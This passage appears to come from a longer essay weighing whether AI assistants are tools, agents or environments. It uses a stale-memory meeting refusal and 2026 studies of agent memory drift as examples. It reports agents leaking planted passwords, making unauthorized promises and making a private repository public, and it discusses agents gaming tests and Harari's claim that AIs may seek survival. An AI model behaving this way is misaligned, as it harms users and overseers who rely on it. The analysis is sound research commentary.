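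Wegner (1997) argued, more radically, that interactive systems can do things no algorithm can and are therefore more powerful than Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. One of his examples was a bank account. The result of checking the balance depends on earlier deposits and withdrawals, which the balance-checking operation can neither predict nor control, so describing what the account does requires its history of interactions.

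Many computer scientists did not accept this. Prasse and Rittgen (1998), in *Why Church's thesis still holds*, reply that Wegner's definition of computability differs markedly from the classical one. The University of Edinburgh's *Feedback on Wegner Paper*, written for students, calls his arguments "all faulty in one respect or another", though it finds a good idea among them. A bank account can follow an ordinary algorithm at every step, so keeping a record of deposits doesn't make it more powerful than a computer.

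The case for treating AI as a system with state depends only on Wegner's observation about the bank account, and his practical advice doesn't depend on the disputed theory either. He wanted systems to check their results while running, as well as being tested beforehand. He also noted that tight limits on how a system interacts with the outside world can make an unpredictable system predictable. He called descriptions of such limits "harnesses", after the harness that restrains a horse and puts its strength to use.

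### Accidents in which nothing breaks

In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), the MIT engineer Leveson writes that every component met its specification when Europe lost the first Ariane 5 rocket and NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander. The losses happened because the designers had not foreseen the combined effect of the components. Leveson therefore treats safety as control of a whole system, whereas safety engineers traditionally looked for the part that had failed.

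In her account, a controller may be a person or software. It chooses actions using a "process model" of the current condition of whatever it controls, and feedback keeps that model up to date. An accident can happen when the process model no longer matches reality, even if the controller is otherwise working well.

The Northfield refusal fits this account. No component broke. The harness retrieved a relevant note, the model followed it, and the owner had given the assistant permission to decline meetings. But the memory store still represented a dispute that had ended, and nobody had required the software to keep time limits when it shortened a note. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) says that most losses involving software come from mistakes of this kind in the requirements.

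Her main case is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands. Workers had replaced a reactor's catalyst and, as part of the restart, were warming the reactor with a liquid called ethylbenzene. Scientists had originally shown that the catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, but its composition later changed and nobody repeated the test. During the restart, it did react. As gas built up, an automatic device closed an outlet to keep liquid out of the flare system, as its designers intended, but this also trapped the gas inside. The pressure then rose too fast for the relief valves.

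The original test was sound, but it covered the catalyst only as it was at the time. Leveson suggests that a check for changes in the catalyst could have warned the company that an assumption behind its safety analysis no longer held. An AI company could list what it assumed when it tested an assistant, such as a short memory or a single user, and test again when one of those assumptions fails. Moerdijk is closer to a company replacing one model with another, though, because a catalyst can't change its own later behavior as an assistant can by writing notes to itself.

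Leveson also complicates the idea that a tool's effects trace back to somebody's act. In 1995 the pilot of an American Airlines jet near Cali, Colombia, entered R into the navigation computer instead of ROZO, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. She lists seven explanations, from a rushed crew to the lack of an international standard for navigation databases, and each one fits the facts. Investigators who want someone to blame tend to stop when they find a suitable person. The Northfield refusal can also be traced to several people, because the owner forgot to mention the settlement, the developers allowed notes without expiry dates, and the company tested only with empty memory.

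### What an agent carries forward

Ding and colleagues call an agent "always-on" if it keeps its identity between sessions, maintains lasting information of its own that can change, and uses that information in later actions. An agent that wakes once a day and reads its notes meets this definition. Running continuously isn't enough if the agent wipes everything between requests.

If an agent forgets everything after each task, a safety check can concentrate on whether its current instructions are harmless and its current actions are permitted. If both are true, the agent should behave acceptably. That check is no longer enough once old information can shape or authorize new actions. Besides memories, an agent may carry permissions, passwords, lists of unfinished tasks, records of past decisions, files it shares with other agents, and conditions that trigger its actions. It may also have made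 commitments to outsiders, which software engineers can't edit.

Ding and colleagues propose six questions to ask about any stored item, which they call axes. The Northfield note does badly on most of them:

| Axis | Question | The Northfield note in June |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | What permits this item to influence an action? | An instruction that lapsed in May |
| Scope | Which users, tasks, tools and times does it cover? | Every Northfield meeting, with no time limit |
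| Mutability | Can someone revise, replace or lock it, or let it expire? | The owner can edit it, but it never expires |
| Provenance | What source, date and processing produced it? | A remark in March, which the software shortened and saved without a date |
| Recoverability | Can someone undo the item and the decisions it led to? | Deleting the note is easy, but Northfield has already received the refusal |
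| Actionability | Is it evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment to act? | A temporary request that now works as a standing policy |

The axes overlap. For example, it is hard to establish an item's authority without knowing its provenance. An item that can trigger an action also needs stricter treatment than one that only informs, because a mistaken fact in an agent's memory may lead to a poor answer, but the agent may carry out a mistaken procedure.

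Researchers have paid much more attention to building state than to undoing its effects. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues classified, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and 200 with writing it, but only 27 offered any way to roll back decisions that the information had affected. None reported how often recovery worked after corruption, or what resources it required. The survey does not cover the whole field, and its counts depend on how the researchers classified each work. But they searched especially hard for work on rollback and permissions, so the gap is unlikely to be due entirely to how they searched.

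Ding and colleagues argue that overwriting wrong information is not enough when an agent keeps it and acts on it in ways that matter. For example, the owner could overwrite the Northfield note in seconds, but that would not bring back the meeting. Ding and colleagues accept that overwriting works for short-lived information, so developers may have little need for rollback if most of what agents store is disposable.

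### Word processors have state too

The main objection is that databases and word processors also have state, and everyone calls them tools. A word processor reopens yesterday's document and keeps the user's preferred font. Wegner's own example of a system with state was a bank account. If having state disqualified software from being a tool, very little useful software would be one. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly observe, in their analysis of AI risk, that conventional software already uses feedback and complex decision rules.

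The objection is right about state alone. People wrote both the output rule and the update rule for a bank account. Deposits increase the balance, withdrawals reduce it, and a customer with a list of transactions can check the result by hand. The balance always changes by the same rules. That would satisfy most people who expect a tool to behave the same way each time they use it.

An agent is different because nobody wrote its output rule in that sense. No developer decided how a note about Northfield should affect an invitation from Northfield's parent company. The response depends on weights learned in training, and often on notes the model wrote. Andrikopoulos points out that an ordinary system setting either takes effect or returns an error, while a written instruction only makes a model more likely to comply. Conflicting instructions may make its behaviour more variable without producing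 an error message.

Harel's Thursdays with the aircraft engineers showed that systems without AI can also have unspecified behaviour. But those engineers could decide what the button should do in each state, put it in a diagram and have a pilot check it. Nobody can draw a complete diagram of that kind for a large language model. Fixed permissions rule out some actions, but they don't specify which of the remaining actions the model should take in each state.

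Permission to act is a separate matter. If the assistant had only been able to draft replies, the owner would probably have seen the refusal to Northfield and deleted it. Because the assistant could also send replies, the owner lost the meeting. But permission to act doesn't by itself make something less of a tool. A standing order at a bank moves money every month without anyone approving the payment, and it raises few philosophical questions because the customer specified the amount, the date and the recipient.

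Tests may predict an AI system's behavior less well when its state changes with use. A coding agent that starts each task in a fresh copy of the software may still behave in ways nobody specified, and with broad permissions it could do serious damage. But testers can recreate its starting condition as often as they like, so a thousand clean tests would be good evidence about its next task of the same kind. An agent that keeps changing its own notes can move further from the condition the testers examined each time it is used.

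This suggests that a combination of features separates these systems from ordinary tools. When a system keeps state and behaves in ways nobody specified, there is less reason to expect it to work tomorrow as it did in testing, and permission to act makes the consequences harder to catch. Sienicki and Sienicki reach a similar conclusion about AI in general. They think it differs from earlier technology in how it combines familiar features, and they recommend assessing the model, controller, memory, tools and credentials together.

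Spam filters are a harder case because calling them tools seems natural, yet many have all the ingredients. They learn from the messages people mark as junk, nobody specifies how they classify each new message, and they move mail without asking. The best explanation is that the combination comes in degrees. A spam filter can take very few actions, and the user can usually recover a lost message from the junk folder. An email assistant that could only move invitations to a folder called "probably decline" would be much closer to a spam filter, even if it had the same model and notes as the one that turned Northfield away.

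## The cases for calling AI an agent or an environment

Some critics think that focusing on stored notes and changing state misses what is new about AI. They want to stop calling it a tool, but for different reasons. Harari and others call it an agent because it makes decisions that people used to make. Writers influenced by the media theorist Marshall McLuhan call it an environment because it changes the people who live with it.

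### Harari's knife

Harari told his audience at Davos that a person decides whether to use a knife to cut salad or to commit murder, but AI is a knife that can make that choice by itself. Digital Watch's transcript shows that he also said AI's abilities to learn, invent and lie set it apart. He had made a similar argument in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, a 2024 interview about his book *Nexus*, saying that people still decided what to print with a printing press and which cities to bomb with an atom bomb. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a guest post for the bookseller Barnes & Noble, he adds that Gutenberg's press could copy the Bible but couldn't write a new commentary on it.

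Harari's most useful example is a coffee machine, which he described to Morning Calm (2025), Korean Air's magazine. An ordinary espresso machine is only automated. It would be AI if it watched him for several weeks, concluded that he probably wanted an espresso and made one before he pressed the button. The next day it might offer him a drink it had invented, the "Bespresso".

This coffee machine keeps a record of its user, changes with the record, starts without a command and makes something new. An engineer could leave out any of these features. A timer can have coffee ready before anyone presses a button, and simply averaging last month's brewing times could predict when Harari will want an espresso. Harari includes all four features in the word "agent", but his example doesn't show which one separates an agent from a tool. His knife comparison has the same problem, because a landmine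 goes off without anyone choosing the moment, yet few people would say that it decides whom to kill.

Harari's warnings also go further than his premises. He said at Davos that AIs have no body or mind, but that AI agents can acquire a will to survive. He compared leaders who use AI to fight their wars with the British king who, in the traditional story, hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries against the Picts and Scots and lost the country to them. The mercenaries took over because they wanted the land. The story illustrates what could happen if AI systems pursued their own goals, but it isn't evidence that they do. *Ethics, regulation and the new artificial intelligence, part II* (2010) suggests that such stories grip people because social fears often arise when something blurs the boundary between two categories, here tool and agent. This may explain the fear, but it doesn't establish whether the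 fear is justified.

Harari still has a serious point about who decides. Someone who buys a printing press chooses which books to print, but a bank that installs an AI system to assess loans has not chosen which applicants will get loans. Whether this makes the system an agent depends on the definition of "agent".

### Definitions that depend on the observer

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that computer scientists define agency differently from lawyers and economists. In ordinary business, an agent is someone who does a job on another person's behalf. An estate agent makes many decisions, but the purpose of selling the house still comes from the owner. An email assistant could be an agent of this kind and still satisfy the tool metaphor's third claim. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adds that AI researchers generally set much looser conditions for agency than people apply to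 humans.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders proposed one of these looser definitions in 2004. They required an agent to be interactive, autonomous and adaptable. In their terms, an interactive system changes its state in response to a stimulus. An autonomous system can also change its state without one. An adaptable system can change the rules that take it from one state to the next.

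Whether a system meets these conditions depends on what Floridi and Sanders call the level of abstraction, meaning the set of features an observer chooses to look at. Northfield, the supplier in the earlier example, sees only the assistant's replies and would be right to say that the assistant's rule for invitations has changed. The developers can also see the notes, and they would be right to say that only the notes have changed.

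Floridi and Sanders used this method to argue that computers are, or may soon be, moral agents. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) replied using the same levels to show differences between computers and human moral agents. The method makes it easier to see what people disagree about but evidently doesn't settle the disagreement.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett also started from the observer, describing three ways of predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance relies on physics, and the design stance relies on how the thing was designed to work. The intentional stance treats it as a rational agent that acts on its beliefs to get what it desires. The email assistant's owner could in principle trace the currents through the chips or read the harness's code, but it is much quicker to assume that the assistant is trying to keep the owner's mornings free.

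For Dennett, the intentional stance is justified because it works. It doesn't require the assistant to have intentions in Margaryan's demanding sense. It can even incorporate the state view by treating the note about Northfield as an outdated belief. Declining the meeting is sensible for anyone who believes the dispute is still going on.

### Device or agent?

A stone falls in a curve. Anyone who says that it "wants to reach the ground" still has to explain why it takes that path, so Newton's laws do better. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this kind of comparison into a calculation. They start with a record of everything a system received and everything it did, and describe it in two ways. A device description gives a rule that leads from the record so far to the next output. An agent description gives a goal, and assumes that the system usually picks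 the best action for reaching it. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives:

P(agent | record) = A / (A + D)

Here A is the probability of what the system did under all the agent descriptions taken together, and D is the same probability under the device descriptions. In the most general version, shorter descriptions get more weight.

The thermostat is a borderline case because describing it as a device ("heat the room if it is colder than the setting") is about as simple as describing its goal ("keep the room close to the setting"). The network that chose moves in AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, is much easier to classify as an agent. Describing it as a device takes an enormous list of weights, while its goal is just to win at Go. This is true even when the network reacts to each position without searching ahead.

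Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a yellow triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the calculation favoured the device description by hundreds of millions to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the calculation favoured the agent description by about 940 to one. When it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough, the agent description was still favoured by nearly 100,000 to one because the balloon was hard to reach. The method can therefore classify a fairly incompetent system as an agent. It gave a 92 per cent probability that a triangle moving at random was a device.

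A description of something as a device may use its whole history, so a device can have state. A bank account, for example, remains a device however long its history. The agent view is therefore different from the state view, though the coffee machine example does not distinguish them.

The result depends on which descriptions the observer includes, and Orseau and colleagues accept that it is subjective. They leave out Dennett's design stance, which is how people explain most tools. A tin opener, for example, is easier to understand by asking what it is for than by working through its physics or attributing desires to it. Because the test has only two possible results, it may classify something as an agent when it is better described as a well-designed machine.

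### What if the world worked differently?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Discovering Agents* that an agent is a system that would have changed its policy if its actions had had different effects. A policy is the rule that leads from the information a system has to what it does. Orseau's method, by contrast, considers only what a system actually did. Their counterexample to it is a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock stops the water, but it is not an agent by their test, because it would have been the same size if the pipe had been wider.

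Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. Its chances of getting the cheese are:

heading right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

heading left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

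The mouse should head right. If an experimenter makes the ice so slippery that the mouse moves the way it chose only a quarter of the time, the two figures swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn about the ice will head left. It will also head left if the ice is unchanged but the cheese is usually on the left. These switches show that the mouse's choice depends on its consequences.

A further experiment shows that the mouse's position matters to it only as a means of getting cheese. If the experimenter hands out cheese regardless of where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops adjusting to the ice. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, experiments like these identify every decision in a system and the goal it serves. One assumption is that agents always choose what is best for their goals, which real mice and software do not always do.

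The thermostat fails the test. Its policy is to switch on the heater when the room is too cold, and it would keep following that policy if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, making the room colder. The designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its creation process as an agent. They say that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. This supports Bryson's view that a robot's goals come from the people who make it.

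A route planner is harder to classify because "policy" could mean two things. If it means the list of turns for a particular journey, the planner adapts it without help, giving the driver new turns when traffic data show that a bridge has closed. If it means the search procedure, the closed bridge is only a new input and the procedure stays the same. An ordinary planner does not adapt, though, when the effects of its instructions change. If a translation error makes the app say "left" instead of "right", drivers get lost, but the planner keeps giving the same instructions until an engineer corrects the error.

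Suppose someone asks a coding agent to fix a bug but doesn't mention that the program's code has moved to a new folder. The agent edits a file in the old folder, runs the program and gets the same error. After a few attempts it searches for the right folder and makes the repair there. Kenton and colleagues say that a trained policy generally isn't an agent, because it is frozen after training and won't adapt. The coding agent's weights are frozen too. If its policy is the complete rule for choosing the next action from everything in the transcript, the policy never changed. But if its policy is how it goes about fixing bugs in this project, the policy changed within minutes because of the failed attempts recorded in the transcript, without an engineer changing it.

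Kenton and colleagues treat human beings as clear cases of agents partly because it is easy to tell a person, in ordinary language, that an action now has different consequences. This reason also applies to the coding agent, since someone could have told it about the folder just as easily.

The test is therefore more informative when its answer is a matter of degree. The thermostat needs a person whenever its one action has a new effect. The route planner can handle new roads, and the coding agent can handle many kinds of surprise in a software project. The more kinds of change a system can handle, the less people can rely on having anticipated what it will do when something blocks it.

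The method also fails when a robot and a human share a goal and the robot has to work out what the human wants. When Kenton and colleagues applied the algorithm to this case, it attributed every decision to a single agent. They regard this as a mistake to fix in later work, but a defender of the tool metaphor might welcome it, because an assistant whose goals exactly matched its user's would look like part of the user on this test. Real assistants don't match their users' goals that closely, as Northfield found out.

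### Frames and profiles

The trouble over the word "policy" is an example of a general problem. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, start from four common conditions for agency and argue that each depends on a choice by the observer:

1. An agent has a boundary. But someone poking at things with a stick could count the stick as part of the person or part of the world.
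2. It is the source of its own actions. A bird flapping its wings seems to be, and a wall falling under a wrecking ball does not, but a causal analysis can give different answers depending on which variables it includes.
3. It has a goal. But a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have exactly that as its goal, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.
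4. It adapts. But a fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs can count as adaptive or unchanging, depending on which changes matter.

This explains why Osmond and Jego can say that an agent with new notes hasn't changed, while its owner finds that it has. They count only the model as the agent, while the owner includes everything the company switched on.

Abel and colleagues call such choices arbitrary and admit that it is unclear how to defend one over another. Some choices can still be better than others. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but police can enforce speed limits because everyone agrees to measure cars against the road. An owner who wants to know what an assistant may do tomorrow has good reason to include its notes and permissions, while a researcher comparing two models has good reason to leave them out. Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical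 argument rather than a formal proof, and they don't measure how much the answer varies across sensible frames, though a person would presumably count as an agent in nearly all of them.

The philosopher Leonard Dung avoids giving a single answer. As Ranisch and Salloch (2026), in *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship*, explain, Dung describes a system by an "agency profile" with several dimensions. Autonomy here means functioning without intervention by an outsider, and intentionality means the ability to act for reasons. Applied to the same three systems, the profile looks roughly like this:

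| Dimension | Thermostat | Route planner | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Slight: one rule | Strong, but only for journeys | Strong across many tasks |
| Autonomy | Runs for years unattended | Waits for each request | Works alone for hours |
| Efficacy | Controls one heater | Needs a driver | Depends on its permissions |
| Planning | None | Whole routes | Many kinds of steps |
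| Intentionality | Hardly anyone thinks so | Doubtful | Disputed |

The thermostat has more autonomy than the route planner but can't plan at all, so a single scale from tool to agent would hide this difference. A profile doesn't specify how much of each quality makes something an agent, so anyone who needs a firm line, such as a legislator, will still have to draw one. It also leaves out memory. Two coding agents might have the same profile today even though the harness wipes one agent's memory after every task and lets the other build up notes for a year.

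The agent view explains behaviour that state alone cannot. If a bank blocks a withdrawal, the account doesn't look for another way to pay. If someone moves a coding agent's files, the agent probably will look for them, and an observer who knows its goal can predict this without examining its weights. The view's weakest point is that behaviour rarely reveals exactly what the goal is. A coding agent that aims to fix the bug and one that aims only to pass the tests may behave the same way for months, until it becomes possible to pass the tests without fixing the bug. An observer who has guessed the wrong goal will then confidently predict the wrong behaviour.

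### AI as surroundings

In *Your AI Is Not a Tool*, Michael Sacasas (2026) argues that AI is an environment that changes its users from the inside while they believe they haven't changed, whereas a person can pick up a tool and put it down again. He is especially critical of the advice to use AI wisely. In his view, smartphones and social media have been a nearly 20-year experiment on a whole society, and they shaped even the most vigilant users.

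Sacasas takes the idea partly from McLuhan, who compared the content of a medium to the meat a burglar carries to distract a watchdog. Sacasas also relies on the social critic Ivan Illich, who came to believe that the age of tools had given way in the mid-twentieth century to an age of systems. As Sacasas understands the distinction, people can stand over a tool but not outside a system. Illich wanted to study how tools affect people's perception rather than what people can do with them.

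Even critics of technology can treat AI as a neutral tool. Pope Leo's encyclical about AI says that technology isn't neutral because it takes on the characteristics of the people who devise, finance, regulate and use it. The writer Antón Barba-Kay, whom Sacasas quotes, replies that this is what people mean when they call technology neutral, and that it still suggests AI will be fine in good hands. He adds that the word "tool" implies a limited set of uses, but AI has as many uses as language and changes the conditions under which people choose.

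This is an objection to the tool metaphor's third claim, that the purpose comes from the user. Suppose the firm's owner had an assistant that could only draft replies, kept no notes and never started by itself. The owner reads every draft and approves or rejects it. After a year, the owner writes shorter messages, finds long ones irritating and no longer thinks of telephoning a supplier who is upset. Every draft served the owner's purpose at the time, but over the year the drafts helped to form the owner's purposes. The assistant has no state and no autonomy, and no test of it would detect the change in the owner.

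In *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies* (*Science*, 2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue that large models are a way for people to use information that other people have accumulated, rather than intelligent agents. They compare the models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which have reorganized whole societies without deciding anything. Nobody supposes that a market price has a mind, for example, even though it sums up what many buyers and sellers know and want.

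Harari and these four scholars therefore draw opposite lessons from the printing press. Harari thinks AI differs from the press because it can write a new commentary on the Bible. On the cultural view, that commentary would be a rearrangement of what generations of human commentators wrote. This reasonably describes a chatbot answering a question. It describes the coding agent less well, because the model's use of human knowledge doesn't by itself explain why the agent went looking for the missing folder.

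An AI system can be both an agent and an environment, and Harari describes AI as both. At Davos he predicted that most of the words in people's minds would soon originate in a machine, and worried about children who talk mainly to AI from birth. Neither concern depends on whether the machine is an agent. Kenton and colleagues also describe a case where both views apply. Some researchers had proposed training a recommendation system on clicks predicted by a model of its users, instead of on real clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change people's opinions. But if engineers build that model from data about past users, as they often do, it reflects how people respond to being influenced, and training would adapt the recommendations to those responses. By Kenton's test, the system's influence on people's opinions would then be goal-directed, unlike a motorway's effect on a town.

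The environment view explains how a system can behave consistently and still have large effects that nobody intended, but it is hard to say what would count as evidence against this view. Sacasas cites a reader at a company of 600,000 people who says that the teams using AI most carefully are losing the ability to tell a good option from a merely safe one. He describes this as anecdotal. Comparing those teams with similar ones that didn't use AI would be more convincing.

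The view that anything shaping its users is no longer a tool may also rule out most tools. Clocks changed how people think about a working day, and cars changed where they live. Illich himself didn't always see a conflict between being a tool and shaping users. According to Brake's *The Anti-conviviality of Generative AI*, in 1973 he was asking whether the user controls the tool or the tool, and by extension its creator, controls the user, and he still called it a tool.

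## Does an AI system stay the same between uses?

The second of the five claims implied by the word "tool" is that an assistant behaves the same way in each use. A tester can check this by giving it the same task at different times and comparing the results. This is much quicker than finding out how an assistant changes its users, which could take years.

The tester first has to decide what counts as the assistant. It could be the model alone, which one company may supply to thousands of others. It could be the product, which is the model plus the harness, standing instructions and default settings that every customer gets. Or it could be an installation, which is one customer's copy of the product, including that customer's notes, files and permissions. The owner who missed the meeting with Northfield had the same model and product as other customers but a different installation.

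### The same messages with more memory

Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) show in *Remembering More, Risking More* that testing an installation by letting it run for a long time and counting its mistakes can be misleading. They had an agent with memory and an agent without it answer the same 1,867 emails from one mailbox at Enron, the American energy company, dating from January 2000 to August 2001. An automated judge counted violations, such as leaking private information or making promises that nobody had authorized.

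The agent with memory committed more violations overall than the agent without it. But the rise in its total does not by itself show that its growing memory was making it worse, because the other agent's total rose too. A running total can never fall, and the emails were becoming more numerous and more sensitive as Enron headed for collapse.

To isolate the effect of memory, Al-Tawaha and colleagues kept the test messages fixed and varied only what the agent had stored:

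1. They started with an empty memory, ran the agent through the first part of a long stream of messages and froze a read-only copy of its memory.
2. They gave the agent 40 fixed test messages, called probes, without letting it store any of them.
3. They gave the same probes to the same model with no memory.
4. They counted a violation as memory-induced only if the response with memory was unsafe, the matching response without memory was safe, and they could trace the unsafe content to something in the memory.
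5. They repeated the process with longer and longer histories, adding 200 messages each time.

The result for a history of ℓ messages is a simple fraction:

q(ℓ) = memory-induced violations / number of probes

Besides Enron, they used two invented offices, a medical practice and a university registrar, each with about 4,000 interactions. None of the messages was an attack. They compared eight memory designs. Those that searched widely through the whole history reached rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 in the invented offices, or 12 to 20 of the 40 probes. A design that favoured recent messages often stayed between 0.1 and 0.2, however long the history. The rates on the Enron emails were lower, at about 0.05 to 0.15, but followed the same pattern. Shuffling the history changed the results for some designs but did not remove the upward trend, so the amount of stored material mattered more than its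 order.

Designs that relied on summaries also tended to do worse. In one case, an agent processed two emails about severance pay, one promising £15,000 to an employee and the other £25,000 to a colleague. It stored a summary in which European staff received £15,000 to £25,000. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent replied, "You will receive £20,000," a figure that appeared in neither email.

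These rates are a poor guide to how often violations happen in real offices, because Al-Tawaha and colleagues chose hard probes. They ran a pilot and kept harmless messages on which at least one memory design had failed. If such messages made up 2 per cent of an office's email and nothing else ever went wrong, a rate of 0.4 on the probes would mean violations in 0.8 per cent of all messages. They report that randomly chosen messages showed the same upward trend at lower rates.

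The automated judge also overcounted memory-induced violations. A person who checked 855 pairs of responses agreed with only 81 of the 161 violations that the judge had labelled as memory-induced. Al-Tawaha and colleagues reply that these errors inflate the rate equally at every length of history, so they cannot have produced the rise. But by their own figures, the judge wrongly flagged about 17 per cent of the safe responses written with memory and only 5 per cent of those written without it. False alarms might therefore also increase as the memory grows, which would contribute to the rise.

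Another experiment avoids this difficulty because it needs no judge. The researchers put unique fake passwords in the files of two agent platforms, OpenClaw and SecLaw, and checked whether the exact passwords turned up in the agents' replies, saved files or logs. They filled the agents' memories with up to 20,000 tokens (word fragments) of ordinary, unrelated work, then gave them 20 routine programming jobs. Leaks became more common as memory grew in all seven combinations of model and platform, and no agent ever pointed out the danger. With the longest memory, GPT-5.4 leaked a password in about 10 per cent of jobs on OpenClaw and 30 per cent on SecLaw, but these rates are uncertain because they represent only two and six leaks.

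### The same request with different notes

Al-Tawaha and colleagues varied how much an agent had stored, whereas Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, varied the content of the notes. They built 105 scenarios in which an agent has to choose software settings for a professional task. Each scenario has two sets of notes about the user's private life, one neutral and one revealing a trait, such as impatience or thrift, that has no bearing on the task. In one scenario, the user wants to merge a large product catalogue, and the notes mention that the user likes to skim novels. Irrelevant notes of this kind pushed agents towards choices such as "quick" checks over "comprehensive" ones.

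Dabas and colleagues measured the share of critical settings that were worse when an agent had notes than when it had none. Across eight models, this share was 5% to 12% with neutral notes and 38% to 83% with biased ones. Each comparison used the same model, request and software. At least in these scenarios, these agents did not behave the same way in each use.

An automated process deliberately made the scenarios extreme, revising them over four attempts to make the effect on GPT-5.2 as large as possible. The results therefore show that the effect can happen, but not how often it does. Shared vocabulary caused part of the effect, since a note containing "quick" might lead the model to a setting called "quick". When the researchers swapped notes between scenarios to remove such overlaps, the effect was still 85 per cent of its original size in Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only 41 per cent in GPT-5.4.

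Ordinary memory software made the problem worse by removing context. It often stored a private preference as a general instruction, much as the harness lost the time limit when it shortened the owner's remark about Northfield. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, therefore treats summarizing as writing new state. It also describes research in which individually harmless experiences became harmful when an agent used them together.

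To see whether real software was vulnerable, Dabas and colleagues scanned descriptions of 6,062 tools that agents can use and flagged 608 as having settings that private preferences might affect. They then tried to produce the effect in isolated copies of 50 flagged and 50 unflagged tools, and succeeded with 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the unflagged ones. In one test, biased notes led the agent to make a private code project public, even though the project was covered by American health-privacy law.

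This experiment compares installations rather than following one over time, so it is the better guide to what happens when two customers with different notes ask for the same thing.

### Notes that agents write themselves

Unlike Dabas and colleagues, who chose the notes in advance, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents decide what to save in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*. They ran 1,600 tasks on sixteen models in two harnesses, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. In the first chat of each task, the user makes a doubtful claim. The researchers then erase the conversation, keep any notes the agent saved, and ask three neutral questions in a new chat. In one task, the user insisted that throwing things away is never right and recommended keeping everything under a system called "Sentimental Archiving". When the researchers asked in the new chat for a decluttering guide for a client,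 the agent told the client to catalogue every item.

Later answers relied on the user's claim in 68.1 per cent of runs where the agent had saved the claim and 35.6 per cent of runs where it had not. The second figure is well above zero because a model can favour the same view without any notes. Saving was not randomly assigned, so an agent inclined to accept a claim may be more likely both to save it and to repeat it. But the gap was still 28.4 percentage points among runs of the same task, and 25.3 points among runs with the same model and harness.

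Mao and colleagues also tested interventions on one model, MiniMax-M3. In Hermes-Agent, a strong instruction against saving the claim cut the save rate from 22.8 to 14.2 per cent and the failure rate from 35.3 to 29.3 per cent. Two requests to correct the stored note reduced failures about as much, to 29.9 per cent, although about three quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes afterwards. The presence of a note therefore can't fully explain the failures, and the requests may have worked partly by changing how the notes presented the claim.

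Agents often changed users' claims when recording them. In 38.8 per cent of runs, the agent gave the claim more authority than the user had, for example by recording an opinion as a settled fact. In 25 per cent, it did not record that the claim came from the user.

Newer models fail much less often. In Hermes-Agent, the failure rate fell from 70.8 per cent with GPT-5.5 to 15.2 per cent with GPT-6 Sol. But saved claims still affect newer models. The latest models in the four families that Mao and colleagues compared failed in 40.8 per cent of runs with a saved claim and 16.8 per cent of runs without one.

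Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, describe how such errors could build up. An agent may distort a fact a little each time it summarizes its notes, or keep reinforcing a poor way of doing a job. One remedy they discuss is to let old notes fade:

weight = exp(−(t/η)^κ)

Here t is the time since the software last retrieved the note, η sets how slowly notes fade, and κ sets the shape of the curve. If κ is 1 and η is 30 days, an unused note keeps 37 per cent of its weight after 30 days. But every retrieval resets t to zero. If Northfield wrote once a week and the software retrieved the note each time, the note's weight would never fall below 79 per cent. The formula removes unused notes, but the Northfield note did harm because the software kept using it.

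Keeping memory can also improve an agent's performance. *MemGuard* (2026) tracked agents that kept one growing memory through a long series of tasks and found that they gradually came to outperform agents without memory. Claims of improvement need the same controls as claims of harm, because a run of easier tasks could look like learning. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) recommends comparing a changing agent with one that does the same tasks without updating anything, and also testing the changed agent with its stored material switched off.

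Some products also change more than others. *EvoLink-Bench* (2026) compared records of agents' stored state from before and after they worked. Two agent frameworks often changed their stored state. A third, Hermes, could also do so but never did in the available records.

### New weights every five hours

In all these experiments the model's weights stayed fixed, as they do in most AI products. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* criticizes AI companies for discarding their most valuable data by not learning from what happens in use.

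Cursor, a company that makes a coding app, is an exception. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company retrained its coding model, Composer, on its customers' behaviour. Cursor collected billions of tokens from people using the current version and turned their reactions into rewards. It then adjusted all the weights, tested whether the new version had become worse, and released it if the results were good. The cycle took about five hours, so a programmer could be using a different model by the afternoon than in the morning, without having installed anything.

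Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users at the same time. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3 per cent. Cursor produced these figures about its own product, and Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error. The figures suggest that the model became slightly more useful on average, but small average gains can hide larger changes in particular kinds of work.

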